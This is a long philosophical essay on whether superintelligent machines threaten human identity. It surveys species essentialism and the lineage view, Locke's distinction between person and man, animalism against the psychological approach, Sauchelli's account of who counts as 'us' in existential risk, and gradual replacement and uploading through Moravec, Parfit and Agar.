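# Superintelligent Machines and Human Identity

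## The claim, and what "human identity" can mean in it

Some writers hold that machines far more intelligent than people would threaten human identity, meaning what human beings are or what they take themselves to be, even if the machines never killed anyone. In the wider debate about advanced artificial intelligence, physical danger gets most of the attention. *AI Survival Stories*, a survey of the ways humanity might survive, puts the argument for physical danger in two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who rejects the second premise can still think that people would lose something by living alongside such machines.

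In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) begins with concerns about control (whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than they are) and alignment (whether its goals would stay consistent with human values). He then adds "an ontological one: the erosion of human exceptionalism". Ontology is the study of what things are, and human exceptionalism is the belief that humans stand apart from everything else. He writes that if intelligence stops being uniquely human, moral and legal orders that assume its uniqueness will need reinterpretation. This is a much more modest claim than saying that people would lose their identity.

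Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and MIT computing dean Daniel Huttenlocher went further in *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They argued that people have relied mainly on reason to explain the world since the Enlightenment, and that AI is now ending the primacy of human reason. Their examples include AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and arrived at a strategy no human had devised, and halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found in 2020 by having AI model millions of compounds in days. The maxim of the Age of Reason was "I think, therefore I am," so they ask, "if AI 'thinks,' what are we?"

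Other writers emphasize the danger to identity instead of the physical danger. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, called fears of catastrophe overblown and described a risk that is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". The philosopher Sasha Mudd considers a society without the virtues that come from human learning the gravest prospect and ranks rogue AI lower. But the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, includes both dangers, listing the erosion of dignity and human control separately from extinction.

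### Superintelligence and identity

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultra-intelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (Gray, 2023, *The human era is ending*). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Superintelligence is now usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AlphaZero does not qualify, because it excels only at board games.

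Sauchelli points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with humans and leaves open whether it would be conscious. Both points matter for the claim about identity, because the definition guarantees that a superintelligence would outperform humans, but not that it would have an inner life or think in the sense that people prize in themselves.

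"Identity" is the harder word. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. *Identity & identities* gives the example of a woman who looks across a parking lot and judges that a car is hers. She means that very car, not an exact duplicate.

Qualitative identity means sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. A poodle and a Great Dane share the property of being a dog, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* points out, and two poodles share many more properties. A thing can stay numerically the same while its qualities change. The same encyclopedia's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another but is still the same pan.

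Self-conception is the description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, calls it practical identity and distinguishes it from any scientific theory of what a person is. Most people have a jumble of such descriptions. Her list begins with "human being" and includes woman or man, adherent of a religion, member of an ethnic group, and someone's friend. A psychiatrist acts from a self-conception when she keeps a patient's secret because that is what psychiatrists do.

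Korsgaard writes that a person who violates the self-descriptions that matter most to her is "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". Korsgaard has in mind someone who betrays an identity by her own conduct, and the mere existence of a machine that outthinks her does not make her betray anything. Getting from Korsgaard's view to a danger from superintelligence would take a further argument.

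In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson separates the question of what defines someone from whether she still exists. Calling a woman "a different person" after some upheaval assumes that she still exists. Olson also notes that people can define themselves falsely. For example, a man convinced that he is Napoleon may consider being an emperor central to his identity, though he has never been one. So a warning that humans will lose their identity might mean that they will cease to exist, or only that they will give up a belief about themselves, possibly a mistaken one.

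### The argument in standard form

Stripped of its examples, the argument has two premises and a conclusion. The letter F stands for whatever feature makes humans what they are.

(1) Human identity consists in, or depends on, having F.

(2) Superintelligent machines would make it false that humans have F.

(3) So superintelligent machines threaten human identity.

In premise (1), "consists in" is a stronger claim than "depends on". If human identity consists in F, then losing F means losing that identity. If it only depends on F, it might survive the loss by coming to depend on something else, as a shopkeeper's trade might survive the loss of a reputation for honesty.

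The argument also needs F to mean the same thing in both premises, and its meaning can easily shift. Being able to reason is plausibly part of what humans are, and superintelligent machines would plausibly end human primacy in reasoning. But being able to reason is different from being the best at it, and humans would keep the ability even if machines surpassed them. *Wisdom beyond AI doom and acceleration* (TechTalks, 2024), a review of Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's book on the same theme, similarly objects that the question "who are we?" does not follow even if we grant that AI thinks. The review also denies that humans are simply reasoning minds, since they have bodies, passions and goals as well, which challenges premise (1) when F is reason. The objection to the inference is fair, though someone else might be able to supply the step that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher left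 out.

Six candidates for F recur in the debate:

- Species membership: being a member of *Homo sapiens*.
- Being one of "us": belonging to the group whose survival people have in mind when they worry about humanity's future, a group that, as Sauchelli observes, writers on existential risk rarely define.
- A unique trait: having something that no other kind of being has. Intelligence is the usual choice, although Shannon Vallor, in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, denies that faster problem-solving makes a machine "superhuman".
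- Self-governing reason: judging and choosing by one's own reason, as the person does in the Enlightenment's picture.
- Moral rank: counting for more, morally, than other beings do. The law has a rough counterpart, since legal systems, as Chesterman notes, recognise natural persons simply because they are human.
- Self-conception: being able to value oneself under a certain description, for example as a member of the cleverest species on Earth.

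How could a machine make it false that humans have one of these features? The word "threaten" covers at least four answers.

Machines could destroy the bearer of F. If no humans remain, none has F, whatever F is, so identity is lost as part of the physical catastrophe. Machines could instead change the bearer. For example, Eisikovits expects people who hand their judgements to algorithms to become worse at judging.

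A machine could also show that a belief about humans is false. For example, people might believe that only a human mind can compose great music until a machine does it. Strictly, premise (2) fails here, because humans never had the monopoly they believed in. They lose the belief instead, so the argument works only if F is the self-conception that rested on that belief.

Lastly, machines could take away a role. The fastest runner in a school loses that role when a faster pupil enrols, even though her own times haven't changed. Humans could likewise stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet without becoming less intelligent. Much of the public writing is about roles. Kissinger and his co-authors, in The Wall Street Journal, write of redefining "our role in the world", and Al-Rodhan, in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, warns that humanity may "engineer the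 end of its own primacy".

These losses are very unequal. Extinction is permanent, while giving up a flattering false belief may hurt people and still leave them better informed. Whether losing first place is a harm depends on what came with being first.

### Four scenarios

Four simplified futures make it possible to test each candidate for F against the same facts.

In coexistence, humans keep the same bodies, abilities and institutions but live beside machines that outdo them at nearly every intellectual task. The machines injure nobody and give no orders. Chess is already a small example, since players have the same minds they had before AlphaZero. Coexistence is the hardest case for the claim that superintelligence threatens identity, because the only thing that has changed about humans is how they compare with machines.

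In dependence, human bodies stay the same but machines make most decisions. In Scientific American, Eisikovits gave early examples, such as algorithms that help decide whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. If this spread to medicine, the courts and government, people might keep all their legal rights while deciding very little. Eisikovits thinks the species would survive, but with its "way of existing" impoverished. He argues from the general observation that people get worse at what they stop doing. He was writing about narrow tools, so applying his argument to superintelligence is an extrapolation.

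The claim has also met resistance. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) studies autobiographies that language models generate. It names Eisikovits among the writers who treat AI as displacing human judgement, and rejects the assumption that algorithmic mediation must displace the self. It argues that friction with the machine's version of their lives can help people make sense of them. This counts against the view that displacement is inevitable. However, arguing with a text about oneself is much milder than living under a machine's decisions, and dependence on machines could still displace the self even if a generated autobiography does not.

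Merger replaces human parts with artificial ones, a few at a time. Faruque's *Immortality through AI* (2025) examines the best-known forecast of merger, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to converge and technology to free people from ageing and death. The philosopher Pessin, in *The Cyborg Slide Is Coming* (2026), expects a slower and less happy version over the next ten years, in which we gain new abilities but lose parts of our humanity. Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises, separately from extinction, the possibility that AI will help dissolve the "neatly defined human single person". Merger is hard to judge because every step may be small and freely chosen, so that no single replacement looks like the one that mattered.

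In the replacement scenario, machines remain after humans are gone. The cause could be violence, falling births or a complete merger with machines. Some people would welcome this outcome. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* describes writers who predict and wholeheartedly advocate a "post-biological" age of intelligence without bodies. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, four speakers argue that machines could carry Earth-origin life beyond a planet that fragile biological humans may never permanently leave. One line of reasoning in the same study is that AI-led missions could place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, so that something of humanity lasts even if humanity on Earth ends. Whether the capsule would preserve humanity or only a record of it depends on what F is.

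### Humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism

Three families of views with confusingly similar names respond differently to these futures. Humanism holds that human beings have central worth because of something about being human, so a humanist usually accepts some version of premise (1) and has to say which version.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits. According to Public Seminar (2026), Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2002 introduced the term "existential risk" for threats to humankind's potential to become the posthumanity that transhumanists envision. By that definition, a humanity that never changed would have failed to fulfil its potential, and a transhumanist can see merging with machines as the goal of transhumanism.

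Posthumanism has little to do with this hope, despite the shared word. It is the critical view that "the human" of classical humanism is a historical construct, with no fixed boundary separating it from animals and machines. A posthumanist can accept every forecast of what machines will be able to do and still reject premise (1), arguing that humans never had a single defining F for machines to take away.

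## What makes a species the same species

The most literal candidate for F is membership of *Homo sapiens*. Species identity is whatever makes a species the one it is and keeps it the same species over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* separates two easily confused questions: what makes a particular organism a human being, and what makes a population that has existed for roughly 150,000 years one species. Machines could threaten the species' identity only by changing the answer to one of these questions.

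### Essentialism and evolution

An essentialist about species expects to find a trait that all humans have, that nothing else has, and that explains what humans are typically like. The usual model is gold. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, no other atom does, and this structure explains why gold is yellow. For humans, philosophers and scientists have proposed language, reason, morality, humour and the knowledge of death.

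Because of evolution, a species is very unlikely to have a defining trait that all its members share. Natural selection can only work on a population whose members differ, so variation within a species is normal. Some people are missing legs or never acquire language, but they are still biologically human. Looking for the trait in DNA doesn't help, because no genetic property is common to every human.

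Even if every living human shared some trait, mutation, recombination (the reshuffling of genes in reproduction) and random drift could remove it from later generations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species explains. The trait would probably not be unique to humans either, since related species inherit many of the same genes and unrelated ones can evolve the same trait independently.

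Essentialists could once explain variation within a species by supposing that the species has a natural state, which its members reach unless something interferes. Unusual individuals would then be the result of interference. The philosopher Elliott Sober described this way of thinking and argued that it has no place in evolutionary biology. A species has no single form that its members are supposed to reach, and it has no fixed end point, because there is no limit in principle to how far its descendants can change.

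The timing of human evolution is a problem for the view that intelligence defines the human species. Anatomically modern humans appeared about 150,000 years ago, but symbol use, complex toolmaking and coordinated hunting may have become fully established only about 50,000 years ago. If abstract thought and planning were also rare until then, as some researchers claim, humans lived for about 100,000 years without much of what now seems to set them apart.

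Essentialism still has defenders. The philosopher Michael Devitt argues that the ability to interbreed can show that tigers form a species, but not that they are tigers rather than some other species. He thinks something inside the animals must do that, and Devitt (2023) defends an essence that is partly intrinsic to the organism. But any intrinsic trait he might propose for humans is likely to be missing in some of them.

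### A species as one historical thing

In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull proposed that biologists think of a species as an individual in the logician's sense, a single particular thing, rather than as a class of similar things (Ghiselin, 1974, *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*). On this view, "*Homo sapiens*" is a proper name, like "France", and has no definition. People are parts of the species, somewhat as cells are parts of a body, and parts do not have to resemble one another.

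In *A Matter of Individuality*, Hull (1978) added that species must be localised in space and time to play their role in evolution. Chemical elements do not have to be localised in this way. If all the nitrogen in the universe vanished and atoms of the same structure formed a billion years later, they would be nitrogen. But if animals exactly like tigers evolved on another planet, they would not be tigers, because they would share no ancestors with the tigers here. An organism is human because of its place in a network of parents and offspring. According to Brigandt's *Biological Species*, this remains the dominant view among biologists.

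The lineage view has its own problem, because descent alone can't mark out a species. It connects humans to all their ancestors, including ones that were plainly not human. A common convention puts the boundary between species where a lineage branches, so that the parent species ceases to exist and two new ones begin. But *Individuality and the Existence of Species Through Time* argues that treating species as individuals does not by itself justify this convention, and that species have fuzzy boundaries anyway. Brigandt complains that philosophers who call species individuals have stressed how much a species can change but never said what keeps it the same species.

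In *On Human Nature* (1986), Hull went on to argue that even if all humans now shared some set of traits, this would be largely an evolutionary accident, and that anyone who bases ethics on human nature is "basing it on historical happenstance". He wanted people who insist that all humans are essentially the same to explain why human rights depend on this sameness.

This is a good reply to someone who derives rights from an unchanging essence, but it doesn't show that accidental traits are morally unimportant. Humans' ability to feel pain is also an accident of evolution, and it is still an excellent reason not to hurt them.

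### What is left of human nature

*Recent Work on Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer, 2014) describes three ways philosophers have responded to the rejection of the idea that species have essences. Some, like Devitt, defend essences. Others, like Hull and Ghiselin, drop the idea of human nature, and a third group revises it.

Machery (2008) offers the simplest revision in *A Plea for Human Nature*, defining human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. He calls this the nomological notion. Walking on two legs and being startled by a sudden noise are part of human nature in this sense. The belief that water is wet is not, even though nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience and it did not evolve from an earlier trait. Like a field guide's description of a bird, Machery's account describes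 what most members of a species are like without specifying what makes them members. The traits don't have to be universal, unique to humans or permanent. In a later paper, he gives dark skin as an example of a trait that stopped being part of human nature, perhaps 7,000 years ago, when human skin colour became varied.

Machery considers the objection that his notion of human nature is "Canada-dry", after an old French advertisement for a ginger ale that looked and tasted like alcohol but wasn't. On this objection, there is little reason to call it human nature, because it does not define humans, distinguish them from other animals or specify what a normal human is like. He replies that it still serves some of the concept's traditional purposes, since it groups humans as a class that matters to biology and rules out purely cultural explanations of certain traits. That seems right, but a theory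 of human *identity* would need a notion that defines humans and sets them apart.

The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to save a looser kind of essence by treating a species as a cluster of traits that tend to occur together because of common causes. No single trait is required. The causes include shared ancestry, a shared way of life, and interbreeding, which spreads genes through the population. Boyd considered storms, galaxies and capitalism to be clusters of the same general sort. Hull had objected to statistical definitions of species because taxonomists can group organisms by correlated traits in indefinitely many ways. Boyd's requirement of a real underlying cause rules out many of those groupings. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Boyd's account doesn't identify the conditions for belonging to *Homo sapiens*. The account can explain why humans resemble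 one another, but we would still need something like descent to identify who is human.

Maria Kronfeldner, in a 2018 book that Brigandt discusses, concludes that a single concept of human nature can't do everything people have wanted it to, and she replaces it with three. A classificatory nature determines who belongs to the species, and she thinks the key condition is descent from other humans. A descriptive nature records what humans are like. An explanatory nature covers the biological and social resources that make them develop that way. She refuses to add a normative nature that would rank some people as more properly human than others.

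If "human nature" refers to three different things, though, it is unclear why they should share a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this question about a related account by Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz, and cites Kim Sterelny's suggestion that we abandon the term. The worry applies to Kronfeldner's account too, especially since people will tend to hear "human nature" as a standard to live up to, whatever philosophers intend. Her distinction is still useful here, because machines might change what humans are like without changing who is human.

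### Coexistence

On the lineage view, living alongside more intelligent machines would not change the identity of the human species. People would still have human parents and, if they had children, human children. Being less intelligent than machines, by any margin, cannot end a lineage or remove someone from it.

An essentialist reaches nearly the same conclusion for a different reason. If some inner trait makes people human, they still have it after a machine arrives, but the essentialist may have defined it wrongly. Descartes thought language set humans apart because no machine could reply meaningfully to whatever anyone said to it. Now that machines can hold conversations, someone who made language the essence of humanity would have to either count the machines as human or admit that language alone doesn't make something human. The sensible choice is to correct the definition, and people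 remain human when it changes.

Machery's account doesn't need a correction, since it never required the traits in human nature to be unique to humans. Fearful reactions to unexpected noises are part of human nature even though many animals share them. Machines could affect his list of traits only by making a trait rarer among humans, which is easier to imagine if people depend on machines than if they merely coexist with them. The capacity to speak, for example, is an evolved trait that develops only in children who hear language. If some evolved capacity for judgement similarly depended on practice, and most people stopped practising it, it could drop out of human nature in Machery's sense, though those people would still be human.

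### Merger

On the lineage view, people who merge with machines can still belong to the species, even though merger looks like a much more serious threat to it. A woman with an artificial heart and a chip in her brain still has the same parents. Hull even allowed that a synthetic creature built by scientists could belong to the species if it had offspring with ordinary humans.

Changes to how people reproduce would raise doubts about whether the species continued. If heavily modified people stopped having children with everyone else and became a separate population, *Homo sapiens* would cease to exist under the branching convention. Two successor species would take its place, even though nobody had died and the unmodified people were just like their grandparents. Other biologists would say that *Homo sapiens* continued in the unmodified branch. If the whole population changed together, no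 branching would occur to end the species, and it might persist through enormous changes. If people copied their minds into computers and gave up reproducing, the copies would not be new members of the lineage in any ordinary sense.

These outcomes do not determine whether anyone survives. Brigandt explains why many philosophers now deny that an animal must belong to its species in order to exist. A tiger's species can depend on whether a distant population split off, but the tiger is the same animal either way. Likewise, a person could change species without ceasing to exist, even if each person is a human organism, as animalists believe.

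The essentialist has more trouble with merger. In principle, a modified person stops being human on losing the essential trait, but without agreement on what that trait is, no one can say when this happens. On a view like Devitt's, replacing a limb would presumably leave a person human, while rewriting the genome might not. For Machery, the change is statistical, and an evolved trait would no longer be part of human nature once most people had lost it. A brain implant would not become part of human nature even if everyone had one, because it would be manufactured rather than evolved.

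### Replacement

In the replacement scenario, the human lineage ends. Machines that humans built and taught might be cultural heirs, but they would not belong to *Homo sapiens* because they would not be humans' biological offspring. Machery's view gives no reason to include them either, because his list of traits assumes we already know which organisms are human.

The plan to store human DNA in space, which some speakers in the earlier study of AI opinions favoured, is a harder case. If machines grew people from that DNA a million years after the last human died, would the species be back? Philosophers have debated the same question about attempts to recreate the woolly mammoth. Brigandt reports that the answer depends on the concept of species used, and by one count the literature contains at least 28. If similarity of bodies or genes is enough, the new people would be *Homo sapiens*, and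 an essentialist who located the essence in genes would agree. If a species has to be a continuous lineage, the gap is a serious obstacle, unless growing an organism from stored DNA counts as reproduction. Some philosophers have also considered whether a species could remain extinct while having living members.

### Whether anyone means species identity in this sense

The argument from the first section is weak if F is species membership. On the lineage view, its second premise is false in the coexistence and dependence scenarios, and the replacement scenario adds nothing to the familiar warning about extinction. Only merger poses a distinct threat, and only if it changes how people reproduce or splits them into separate populations.

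A lineage can lose its primacy in reasoning, or in anything else, without becoming a different lineage, so Kissinger and his co-authors can't be referring to species identity. Chesterman's "human exceptionalism" isn't about species identity either, since a biological species doesn't have to be exceptional.

An older way of talking about human beings fits these writers better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the scientist, who studies humans as one species among others, with the participant, who asks from the inside what it is to live a human life. Kant was interested almost entirely in humans as rational beings, a kind that could include members of other species and need not include every human. A machine could in principle belong to that kind, even though it could not be born into *Homo sapiens*.

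Someone who opposes splitting humanity into separate species, or who would mourn the end of the human line even if brilliant machines carried on its culture, is talking about the species in the biological sense. But to answer Hull, they must explain why the continuation of a particular lineage should matter so much, and biology can't explain that.

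## Who counts as "us": organisms, minds and heirs

The next candidate for F is being one of "us". Whether a machine could ever be one of us depends partly on what kind of thing each of us is. If we are organisms, no computer will be one of us, however well it thinks, but if we are minds, a computer might be.

John Locke separated these two possibilities in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He held that what keeps a thing the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. If you add one atom to a lump of matter, you have a different lump. But an oak that grows from a seedling and later loses its branches is still the same oak, because a single life continues while its matter changes. Like the oak, a "man", by which Locke meant a human being, is a living body of a certain shape and lasts as long as that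 body's life does.

A person, for Locke, is "a thinking intelligent being" that can reason, reflect and recognise itself as the same thing at different times. A person extends as far back as his consciousness of past thoughts and actions. Locke imagined the soul of a prince, with all its memories, entering the body of a cobbler whose own soul had left. He would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done, but the same man as the cobbler, and the neighbours would notice no change of body. Locke called "person" a "forensic term" because we use it to decide who deserves praise or punishment.

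Locke also retold a traveller's tale about an old parrot in Brazil that answered a prince's questions sensibly, telling him that it belonged to a Portuguese man and looked after the chickens. His point didn't depend on the story being true. He thought that if all parrots talked like this, we would call them rational animals but still parrots. He also thought that a creature with a human body but no more reason than a cat would still be a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* takes this passage as a sign that Locke was open to the idea of non-human persons.

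A reasoning machine is in the same position as Locke's parrot. If it had the right kind of consciousness, Locke could call it a person and hold it responsible for its actions, but he could not call it a man. Philosophers still disagree about whether each of us is fundamentally a person or a man in Locke's sense.

### Organisms or minds

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism and survives in the way organisms do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) explains that this claim is about human persons and leaves room for other kinds of persons, such as robots or angels. Eric Olson compares "person" to "locomotor", a word for anything that moves under its own power, such as a garden slug or a missile. On this view, a human organism can become a person at about the age of two and later stop being one without ceasing to exist. An animalist can therefore grant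 that a machine is a person and still deny that it is one of us.

The main argument for animalism has three premises. A human animal is sitting in your chair. It is thinking. You are the thinking being in your chair. So you are that animal. Anyone who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third has to say that two thinkers share the chair, and then explain which one is you.

On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which lasts as long as there is enough continuity of memory, intention, character and the like. Supporters disagree about how much continuity is enough and whether the same brain has to sustain it.

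The two views give different answers about brain transplants. *Are We Animals?* (Seemuth Whaley, 2021) describes a case in which you have an untreatable illness and your doctor offers to move your brain into another body. Surgeons will keep your old body alive long enough to collect its healthy organs for other patients. After the operation, the patient with your brain wakes up, delighted to have a new body. On the psychological approach, that patient is you. On the usual form of animalism, you are still the animal whose brain was removed, and you are being kept alive until surgeons take your other organs. Most people find the animalist answer very hard to believe.

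Animalists have several replies. Some say that the human animal could shrink to the size of a brain and travel with it, in which case the delighted patient is you after all. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, accepts that such transplants are possible in theory, and defends animalism by asking what would really happen in one. Olson (2016) thinks a removed brain raises a more serious problem, because it would seem to be a "remnant person" who came into existence on the operating table and would be destroyed on being put into a new head. He sees no really satisfying solution, but argues that the psychological approach has the same problem.

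Another response is that we are the parts of human animals that do the thinking. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Jeff McMahan defended views of this kind. An animal digests by having a stomach, and nobody concludes that there are two digesters. Likewise, the animal in your chair could think by having you as a part. This view explains why you would go with your brain if it were transplanted, but it means giving up the commonsense belief that you are the whole animal you see in the mirror.

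### Who is at risk in an "existential risk"

Sauchelli brings this dispute into the debate about AI, starting with definitions of existential risk. Bostrom's definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent destruction of its potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defines existential risk as the permanent loss of a large part of the expected value of humanity. The survey of survival stories mentioned at the start counts both extinction and a loss of autonomy as ways for humanity not to survive. None of these definitions settles whether an AI could be part of humanity. If one could, we would not necessarily be extinct in a future containing only AIs.

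Some of these writers already extend "us" beyond our species. Greaves writes that it would not be a concern in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we bring into being. Sauchelli imagines that a damaged environment leads our descendants to develop heritable traits that make them a new species, but they still speak some of our languages, enjoy our art and improve our technology. He suspects that at least some people who write about existential risk would deny that we had gone extinct.

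So they need an account of "us" that includes descendants like these but excludes dangerous AI. The property he calls H is meant to do this. Something has H if it is a member of *Homo sapiens* or another kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation can be partly cultural, and might require, for example, that the organisms can appreciate and add to what we have made.

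H is narrower than Ord's wording, since a new moral agent doesn't have to be biological. It excludes dangerous AI only by excluding all non-biological AI, including gentle computers. A murderous descendant of ours could still have H.

H does not fit well with the psychological approach. If we are minds, we have H now but might lose it and still exist. Transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) believe this. If everyone uploaded successfully, nothing with H would be left, so a definition based on H would imply that we had gone extinct even though everyone still existed. Sauchelli concludes that these transhumanists must give up either the definition or their hope of surviving without a biological body.

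Some supporters of the psychological approach think that, by the laws of nature, minds like ours need a biological nervous system, and they could repair the definition by adding this requirement. But the nervous system would then matter only because of the mental states it supports, so those states seem to be what makes something one of us. Sauchelli replies that a definition can still be useful if it picks out the right beings for the wrong reason. He also points out that the psychological approach has an odd consequence if we persist through memory, since an event that broke everyone's chain of memories would then be an existential catastrophe even if every human body survived.

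Animalists who think we are essentially *Homo sapiens* have to count evolution into a new species as our extinction. They could avoid this by saying that we are living organisms of any species properly related to *Homo sapiens*, but it is doubtful that a property defined by an open-ended set of alternatives could be what we fundamentally are. On either view, no non-biological AI can be one of us, and a takeover by such machines that ended or crippled the future of human organisms would be an existential catastrophe.

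The answer can change if we are minds and functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and makes a creature cry out or recoil. On this view, a computer with the right organisation could have the same mental states as a brain. Sauchelli allows that a superintelligent system might be one of us if consciousness and everything else that matters to our existence worked this way. If a pandemic killed every human through no fault of the machines, people who accept this view might have reason to think that a future with the machines was better for humanity than one with nobody.

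This reasoning has a gap, because two beings can be the same kind of thing without belonging to the same "we". If having the right sort of mind were enough, conscious aliens who had never heard of Earth would already be some of us, and "we" would survive even if they came here and killed everyone. Sauchelli treats "us" as you, me and the others added together, so he gives no separate account of what makes a group. But the alien example suggests that to say who "we" are, we need both a theory of what each of us is and some relation that ties the members together, such as a shared history.

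Even if a machine were one of us, that would also be little comfort to any particular human, because the machine would be a new individual. Its survival would not save your life any more than a stranger's would.

Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, count as "us". He is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow a digital system to have our kind of consciousness. He adds that machines might deserve moral consideration anyway, as many animals do without being part of humanity.

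### Whether humanity needs human bodies

Another approach starts from what people value about humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes three situations in which the species survives but, in her view, humanity doesn't. In the first, a catastrophe leaves a single man and woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship. She doubts that the survival of *Homo sapiens* in any of these cases would reassure people who worry about extinction.

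If humanity consists of what humans can do and enjoy, it could continue without humans, because uploads or conscious machines might reason, make art and flourish. Bostrom accepts that a transformation taking us out of our biological species could be "very desirable". The philosopher Derek Shiller goes much further. As Finneron-Burns reports, he argued in 2017 that if artificial minds would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them.

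She rejects this conclusion by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity would be extinct if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. She thinks this outcome would be no better than a future with no intelligent life.

To explain why bodies should matter, Finneron-Burns borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who defended siding with one's own species. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who writes the symphonies, but it can matter to *us* that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

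Sauchelli is not persuaded, because he thinks we would need a sufficiently strong reason why this kinship should matter before we let it guide policy. This may be too demanding, since a mother can reasonably care more about her son without showing that he is better than other children. Still, it is reasonable to ask for more than a feeling of kinship, because loyalty to a whole species is much less like a mother's love than loyalty to a family is, and people have used loyalty to large groups to justify terrible things.

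Under Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity could go extinct without any humans dying. In a second version of the virus story, which takes the dependence scenario to an extreme, people come to depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence.

But it is strange to call this extinction. If doctors cured the virus thirty years later, we would have to say that humanity had died out and come back, with many of the same people in it. And if the victims of a world dictatorship are not part of humanity, it is hard to say whom a rebellion would save. It seems better to say that humanity would survive in these cases but lose much of what makes it worth preserving. Finneron-Burns considers this alternative when discussing the philosopher Johann Frick, who values humanity's survival in a flourishing state. The loss would be just as serious, and we would not have to deny that the people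 living through it were part of humanity.

### Replacing a person one piece at a time

In the merger scenario, nobody dies in any obvious way. The roboticist Hans Moravec described an extreme version in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of an awake patient's brain and writes a program that imitates the cells in it. The patient can press a button to switch between the cells and the program, and once she can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the cells and moves on to the next layer. Eventually her skull is empty and, Moravec thought, her mind is running on a computer.

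Sauchelli describes a milder case, in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial material. An organism lasts only as long as its internal organisation is sufficiently continuous, so an animalist would have to say that the original organisms no longer exist by the end. If everyone did this, humanity as the animalist understands it would be extinct. Yet these people would remember their childhoods and might later decide to return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not call this extinction. If so, he says, they should prefer the psychological approach and stop saying that AI threatens us as beings who are essentially *Homo sapiens*.

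Parfit thought that whether the same person survives matters less than it seems. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a machine that destroys your body while recording the state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, while others think you die and a replica replaces you.

He then considered a case in which surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. So it seems that you are neither, and have not survived. But if only one half had survived the operation, you would have survived as that patient. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that what matters is whether someone in the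 future has the right psychological links to you, including memories, intentions and traits of character, and not whether that person is you.

These links come in degrees, which helps us think about gradual replacement. Parfit imagined a range of operations that replace anything from a few of your cells to all of them, with matching changes to your psychology. He thought that in the middle of the range the question "Will it be me?" would have no answer, because there would be nothing more to know once we knew how many cells and mental links remained. On this view, we can ask how much of a person's mental life carried over without having to find the one implant that ended her. She has lost little if her artificial parts leave her memories, friendships and plans alone, but a great deal if a hundred small upgrades overwrite them, even if she agreed to every one.

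All of this assumes that the artificial parts can support consciousness. If they can't, Moravec's patient gradually stops having experiences, while the program keeps producing reports that she feels fine. The surgeon can't tell from her answers whether she is still conscious, because the program would produce the same answers either way.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this uncertainty as a wager in *Humanity's End* (2010). Someone who uploads gets a longer life and a more powerful mind if computers can be conscious, but dies if they can't. Agar thinks that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will offer a long and healthy biological life, so taking the risk would be irrational. The argument is strong for a healthy person but much weaker for someone who will die next week anyway, since she has little to lose.

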